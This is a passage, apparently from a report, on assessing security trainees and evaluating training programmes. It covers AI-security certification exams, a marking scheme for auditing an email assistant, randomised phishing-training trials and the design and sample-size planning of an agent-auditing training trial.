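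Interviews can add information that practical tests miss. *Predicting Students' Success Using Technical Labs as Part of University Admission* (Kivimägi, 2019) studied applicants to a master's course in Tallinn who completed online security labs and a 10- to 15-minute interview. Performance in the labs predicted results in first-semester technical courses, and adding the interview improved the prediction.

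### What a captured flag hides

A flag shows that someone solved the task, but not how. Meinsma and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to measure learning in their three-day contest. A player could guess an answer, and several people could share one account. A series of wrong answers could come from ignorance or from an unclear question, and a player with no answers might have lost interest. They conclude that organisers need to talk to players or read their written solutions to check whether they learned anything.

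Players can also borrow solutions. SpecterOps describes how someone published solutions to several OSCP exam machines in 2019 and cheaters have used reports stolen from other candidates. The exam already required candidates to share their screens and stay on camera. AI has made borrowing much easier, so a flag captured without supervision is now weak evidence of a person's own skill.

Capturing a flag also doesn't show whether the player can explain a flaw to the person who has to fix it. Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024) discuss how to assess this kind of work in a paper for NICE, a US government programme on cyber security education. In their example, students investigate a simulated network and report the attackers' methods. Instructors could mark them separately on identifying the methods, explaining them, judging the risk, following a set procedure and using tools.

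Morris and colleagues ask whether work marked this way is original and whether another expert would give it the same score. They also warn that writing and marking such tests takes a lot of time, which may be why few employers use them. In their survey of 60 professionals, all alumni of one college, 76% said their organisation's interviews included no hands-on task. The others said hands-on tasks had helped them find qualified people, but these were their own impressions.

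### The new certificates in AI security

Several organisations began certifying AI security skills in 2026. Their exams differ so much that the word "certified" means little by itself.

CompTIA, which certifies IT skills, launched SecAI+ in February. According to CompTIA's *SecAI+*, the exam has up to 60 questions in 60 minutes, some multiple-choice and some practical. Securing AI systems makes up 40% of the content. At about a minute per question, the exam can check whether someone knows what prompt injection is, but it leaves no time for the long searches that auditors do.

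Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) announced a much longer exam in April. Candidates spend seven days assessing a complex system built on AI and must submit a technical report to pass.

OffSec, the company behind the OSCP, offered the first exams for its AI Red Teamer certificate in July. According to OffSec's guide, candidates have 24 hours to attack a simulated company and another 24 to submit a report. They need 75 of 100 points to pass. Judging by the point values, five of the eight scored targets involve flaws in AI systems, and those five are worth exactly 75 points.

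Two other machines have no planted route in, which makes the search more realistic. They carry no points, so the score doesn't directly measure false alarms. Six of the scored targets form two chains of three. Someone who can't get past the first machine in a chain will probably miss the other two, so the exam is less reliable than one with eight separate tasks.

OffSec strongly encourages candidates to use AI and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely hard. A pass therefore shows what someone can do with an AI agent, which is useful to an employer whose engineers work that way, but it doesn't show what the person can do when the agent gets stuck.

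GIAC, another certification body, used a formal standard-setting study to set the pass mark for its 82-question exam on automating security work with AI. Such a study can justify requiring 70% rather than 60%, but it doesn't test whether people who pass do better at work. None of these organisations' exam descriptions include evidence on that question. For now, Dana's firm could let candidates with the OffSec or Hack The Box certificate skip the introductory exercises, and still give everyone its own test.

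### A marking scheme for the email assistant

The firm's test could have twelve separate tasks of 40 minutes each, spread over two days. Each task uses a different version of the email assistant:

| | Attack | Repair | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 tasks | 2 tasks | 3 tasks |
| With the firm's usual AI tools | 1 task | 1 task | 2 tasks |

Some of the audited versions should be sound, so that the organisers can record false alarms. Each task is worth ten points:

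| What the markers assess | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 4 | The attack or repair works, or the audit verdict is correct |
| Method | 3 | The notes and log show a sensible idea and a test that could have disproved it |
| Report | 3 | A colleague can repeat the test from the report alone, and the report explains the harm and a repair or, for a sound version, which paths the trainee tested |

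A trainee who captures a flag by luck gets four points instead of ten. One who maps the assistant well but runs out of time before getting the file out can still earn up to six. As in the attack lab, the organisers should run each submitted attack ten times and award the result points in proportion to the number of times it succeeds.

A good report could still be someone else's work, or an AI's. So after the test, an organiser picks two of the unaided tasks at random and spends five minutes on each with the trainee. The organiser changes one permission and asks the trainee to predict the result, as in the early puzzles.

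Two people should mark every method and report without seeing the trainee's name or each other's marks. If their marks differ by more than one point on either, they discuss the evidence. If they still disagree, a third person decides.

The firm should also check how often its markers agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two markers each judge the same 50 reports as adequate or not, and agree on 40 (80%). If each calls 70% of the reports adequate, they would agree on 58% on average even if they assigned those verdicts at random. Their agreement is therefore 22 percentage points above chance out of a possible 42, or about half, a ratio called Cohen's kappa. A result like this suggests that the marking guide is too vague, and adding sample reports with agreed marks should help.

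The firm should keep the unaided and aided scores separate, because an average would hide the difference between them. One trainee might score 45% without AI and 80% with it, while another scores 70% and 75%. The first does slightly better with the tools engineers use every day, but the second is probably a safer choice to supervise an agent that makes mistakes.

To set the pass mark, the firm can give the test to engineers who already audit its systems well. If they score no better than newcomers, the test is measuring the wrong thing. Otherwise, their lowest score is a reasonable initial pass mark.

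Dana's firm can't establish the test's predictive validity on its own. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as large as GAMBiT's, it would need about 64 people with both a test score and a later measure of their work. With ten people, only a correlation above about 0.63 would be statistically significant. The firm could pool results with other firms that use the same tasks, as long as some people with low scores also get to do the work. If only high scorers do, range restriction will make the test look less predictive than it is.

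A trainee who passes should do their first few audits of real systems in parallel with an experienced engineer. The two work separately and then compare their reports. A few audits are not enough for a reliable score, but they are the only part of the assessment that involves flaws nobody planted. If the trainee misses a leak that the engineer finds, the firm can fix the leak before release and give the trainee more practice before they work alone.

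## Testing whether a training programme works

Tests of individual trainees can't show whether the training improved their skills, so the firm has to compare them with similar people who haven't had it. The Dropbox pilot tried this at work, but with too few people to be conclusive. Researchers have run much larger trials of simulated phishing, in which an organisation sends its own staff fake versions of the deceptive emails criminals use to steal passwords. Staff who click a link usually land on a page that explains their mistake.

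### A trial with almost 20,000 hospital staff

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyse eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation randomly assigned each person to one of five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, people who clicked saw a training page, either static tips or an interactive exercise with questions. Each kind came in a general version and a version about the email they had just clicked. The control group saw only an error message.

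The trained groups' click rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice to reset their Outlook account, and 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy.

An organisation that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December would see clicks fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. A fall over time is therefore weak evidence that training works unless an untrained group received the same emails over the same period. This caveat applies to figures from companies that sell training, such as KnowBe4's claim, reported in *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026), that organisations in Africa can reduce their susceptibility by 79% after a year. UC San Diego Health used KnowBe4's material for its compulsory yearly course, and Ho and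 colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the course and how often they clicked.

Among staff who received interactive exercises, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who hadn't. Ho and colleagues think the exercise may have taught them something, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. But people had to answer every question to complete the exercise, and only had to press a button to complete the static page, so those who completed the exercises may have been more careful to begin with.

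Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and they show almost no difference. Across the ten emails, the interactive groups clicked an average of 12.0% of the time and the static groups 12.1%. One reason may be that few people paid attention to either kind of page. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

### What other trials found

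An earlier trial at a company with 56,000 employees had a worse result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports that 14,733 staff received eight fake emails each over 15 months, and that a random half saw a voluntary training page when they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, and the other half 3,087 times. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so it may have reassured people instead of making them more careful. However, only 151 of the 1,000 people sent the questionnaire completed it.

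The company also put warnings above the fake emails for two-thirds of the staff, which cut their clicks by about two-thirds. The effect would be smaller in ordinary use, where genuine emails that looked suspicious would also carry warnings. Still, the gap is large enough that a firm should test a change to the system alongside any training.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found no significant effect of training among 12,511 staff of a financial technology company. Trained staff clicked on 10.5% of the phishing emails and untrained staff on 9.8%. But the control group had only 462 people, because the company had to train most of its staff every year. With a control group that small, training could have lowered the click rate by up to about two percentage points without the study detecting it, so the result doesn't contradict the small improvement at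 UC San Diego Health.

A large sample can shrink quickly during a trial. In *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026) randomly sent about 830 staff at a Norwegian hospital one of two versions of a questionnaire, one of which included a short message meant to make people uneasy about clicking on emails they knew could be dangerous. Only 82 people answered. When the hospital later sent out a fake email, 14 of the 32 people who had seen the message clicked (44%), against 22 of the 34 who had answered the other version (65%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 45-point reduction in clicking to a 3-point increase.

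Yeng and colleagues put everyone who hadn't answered into a separate group. They could instead have compared everyone sent one version with everyone sent the other, which would have kept the random groups intact. But if only one person in ten reads a message, a 21-point effect on readers becomes a two-point effect overall, which 830 people are far too few to detect.

### How much phishing says about auditing

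The weak phishing results are a poor reason to expect that agent exercises will fail, because avoiding a bad link is very different from finding a hidden flaw. Most staff in these trials were busy with other work and gave the training a few seconds. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a later study of 4,554 staff, that people fall for phishing more through inattention than ignorance. A notice about the consequences of failing helped as much as the training page. An engineer who spends weeks learning to audit agents is paying attention, and usually lacks knowledge that the exercises provide.

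Much of the evidence for hands-on security exercises comes from settings where people have set aside time to learn, which is a good reason to test the exercises at work. Phishing training also looked effective in early studies, mostly with volunteers in laboratories who spent several minutes on the material.

The phishing trials also show how to measure behaviour at work. The organisations watched what people did with email on an ordinary day, gave both groups the same tasks and checked their measurements. At UC San Diego Health, Microsoft's automatic scanner had opened some of the links, so the researchers removed those clicks. A similar problem would arise in an audit trial if an automatic tool filed reports under an engineer's name.

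### A trial of agent-security training

Suppose several firms want to know whether their exercises make engineers better at auditing real agents. Every engineer first audits one agent. The organisers pair people with similar results and toss a coin to decide who in each pair starts the programme immediately and who starts nine months later, so everyone eventually gets the training.

| Month | Early group | Late group |
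|---|---|---|
| 0 | Audit | Audit |
| 1–2 | Programme | Usual work |
| 3 | Audit | Audit |
| 4–8 | Usual work | Usual work |
| 9 | Audit | Audit |
| From 10 | Usual work | Programme |

Random assignment matters because firms tend to choose whom to train for a reason. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university where only people who clicked saw the training page. Those people clicked on the next fake email 20% of the time, and everyone else 9% of the time. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of the repeat clicking to lasting differences between people, so the gap doesn't show that the training doubled the risk. If a firm trained its keenest engineers first and compared them with the rest, it would risk crediting the programme with ability they already had.

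This design compares the programme with the late group's usual work, so it tests whether the programme is worth adding. To learn whether the exercises beat other uses of the same hours, the firms would have to give the late group assigned reading and supervised reviews, and they should then expect a smaller difference between the groups.

For each audit, an engineer gets two days with a copy of an agent that one of the firms is preparing to release. Both members of a pair audit the same agent separately, so neither benefits from a worse-built one. The main result is the number of confirmed flaws per audit. A flaw counts as confirmed if an assessor can reproduce the harm from the report. The organisers also calculate a total weighted by severity, for instance one point for a minor flaw, three for a serious one and five for a leak that any outsider could cause. They must fix these weights before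 the first audit, or they could choose ones that favour the programme.

The organisers also plant four flaws in each copy to measure what share each engineer finds. Two should resemble flaws from the exercises and two should not. If trained engineers find more of the familiar flaws but no more of the unfamiliar ones, the programme has taught them to recognise its own examples. The organisers delete these copies afterwards so that no planted flaw reaches a customer.

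Evaluators should also count false alarms, because a programme that only makes people more suspicious can raise the number of reports. In Lain and colleagues' 15-month trial, staff reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise, and 3,531 of them were harmless. The company could handle this because software sorted most of the reports, but an engineer may need hours to check a report about an AI agent.

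The assessors must not know who has had the training, so all engineers use the same report form, and the organisers remove names and shuffle the reports. At the end, the assessors guess which group each report came from. If they are right much more than half the time, something in the reports revealed the groups, and the assessors' expectations may have influenced their decisions.

The audit in month 9 tests whether the skill lasts. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they lasted only a month. Audit skill may last longer, particularly if people use it every week, but nobody has measured this for agents. If the late group can't wait until month 10, it can start after the audit in month 3, but the firms would then have no untrained group to compare against in month 9.

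### How many engineers the trial needs

Suppose people without the training find two confirmed flaws per audit on average, and trained people find three. The number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a* + *b*) / (*b* − *a*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two averages. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which is called 80% power. With averages of 2 and 3, this comes to 7.85 × 5 / 1 = 39.2, or 40 people per group.

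The formula assumes that flaw counts follow a Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady rate. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. Counts from real audits probably vary more, because some engineers are much better than others. If the variance is twice the mean, the trial needs 79 people per group.

Results from the student contest on a fictional bank's network suggest that 79 is the safer figure. The ten teams found an average of 9.8 flaws each, ranging from 4 to 18. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with that average, the gap between the highest and lowest would typically be about ten. The actual gap of 14 implies a variance about twice as large, although ten teams give only a rough estimate.

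Weighting flaws by severity further increases the number of people needed, because a few severe flaws can dominate a person's total. If 60% of flaws earn one point, 30% earn three and 10% earn five, the trial needs 97 people per group instead of 79. The organisers could make the plain count the main result and treat the weighted total as supporting evidence. Detecting a smaller benefit also takes more people, and the trial needs 283 per group if trained people find 2.5 flaws instead of 3.

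If one person in ten leaves, the firms have to recruit 88 people per group to end up with 79. Three two-day audits for each of the 176 people take more than a thousand working days. The firms would have to spend some of that time auditing these agents anyway, but only large employers or several firms working together could run such a trial.

### How a trial can mislead

People who volunteer for training may learn more than colleagues whose manager sends them. *Motivational Framing Strategies in Health Care Information Security Training* recruited staff at three German university hospitals through the intranet or newsletters, so its participants probably already had some interest in security. Randomly assigning people to groups after they sign up keeps the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to people willing to sign up.

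**Drop-outs.** As with leaderboards, the average can rise just because weaker people leave. If 30 people find 2.4 flaws per audit and 10 find 0.8, the average rises from 2.0 to 2.4 when those ten quit. The organisers should therefore keep testing people who quit and count them in their original group. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends publishing a diagram of how many people were assigned, trained, followed up and analysed, so that readers can see how many left at each stage.

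The novelty of the programme could inflate the month 3 result, and the 2024 phishing study suggests that a reminder alone can produce a short-lived gain. If the early group leads in month 3 but not in month 9, the programme probably gave people a temporary push or taught them something they soon forgot. Either way, the firm shouldn't rely on one course to last the whole year.

Instructors who know which flaws the organisers have planted in a test may stress those flaws without meaning to, so a separate team should choose them and keep them secret. Organisers could also raise scores by planting obvious flaws. In Rozema and Davis's phishing trial, people clicked on 7% of the easy emails and 15% of the hard ones, so a company could meet a click-rate target just by sending easier emails.

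**Changing systems.** The model behind an assistant may change between month 3 and month 9, and so may the AI tools that engineers use to audit it. If everyone's count doubles after a better tool arrives, only the difference between the groups in the same month measures the training's effect. The organisers should freeze each copy of a system until both members of a pair have finished with it, and give both groups the same tools.

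People trained early may teach what they learned to colleagues trained later, which shrinks the difference between the groups. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) divided staff at random into 30 groups, partly to keep members of the same department from warning each other about fake emails. In an audit trial, the organisers can assign whole teams to start early or late. With teams of five whose members' results correlate at 0.1, this requires about 40% more people than assigning individuals.

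### A cheaper design for ten trainees

Dana's firm can't run the large trial alone, but it can randomly pick five of its ten trainees to begin now and have the other five begin three months later. Everyone does two half-day audits before the programme starts, two after the first five finish and two after the second five finish. That makes 60 audits in total and takes each person three working days. An engineer from outside the programme checks the reports with the names removed.

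The second round compares five trained people with five untrained ones. The third shows whether the untrained five catch up after training. If each group improves only after its own course, a new tool or an easier set of agents is a less likely explanation, because either would have helped both groups at once.

The groups are too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit. If training raises the true average from two flaws per audit to three, the chance of a statistically significant difference in the second round is at most 29%. If the five trained people averaged 3.2 flaws per audit and the others 2.0, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.2 to 2.6, so the programme might do nothing or might more than double the number of flaws people find.

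The small design can reveal a very large effect. It can also reveal problems that the firm can fix whatever the average result, such as trained people raising twice as many false alarms or nobody testing shared documents. It can't show that a modest gain is real or that one course is slightly better than another. Since everyone has had the training by the third round, it also can't show whether a gain lasts compared with no training.

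Sixteen firms that each ran this design with ten trainees would together have 80 people in each group, about what the large trial needs before allowing for drop-outs. They would have to agree beforehand on the length of an audit, what counts as a confirmed flaw and how to score severity. They would also have to publish every firm's results, because the programme would look better than it is if only the firms with good results published.
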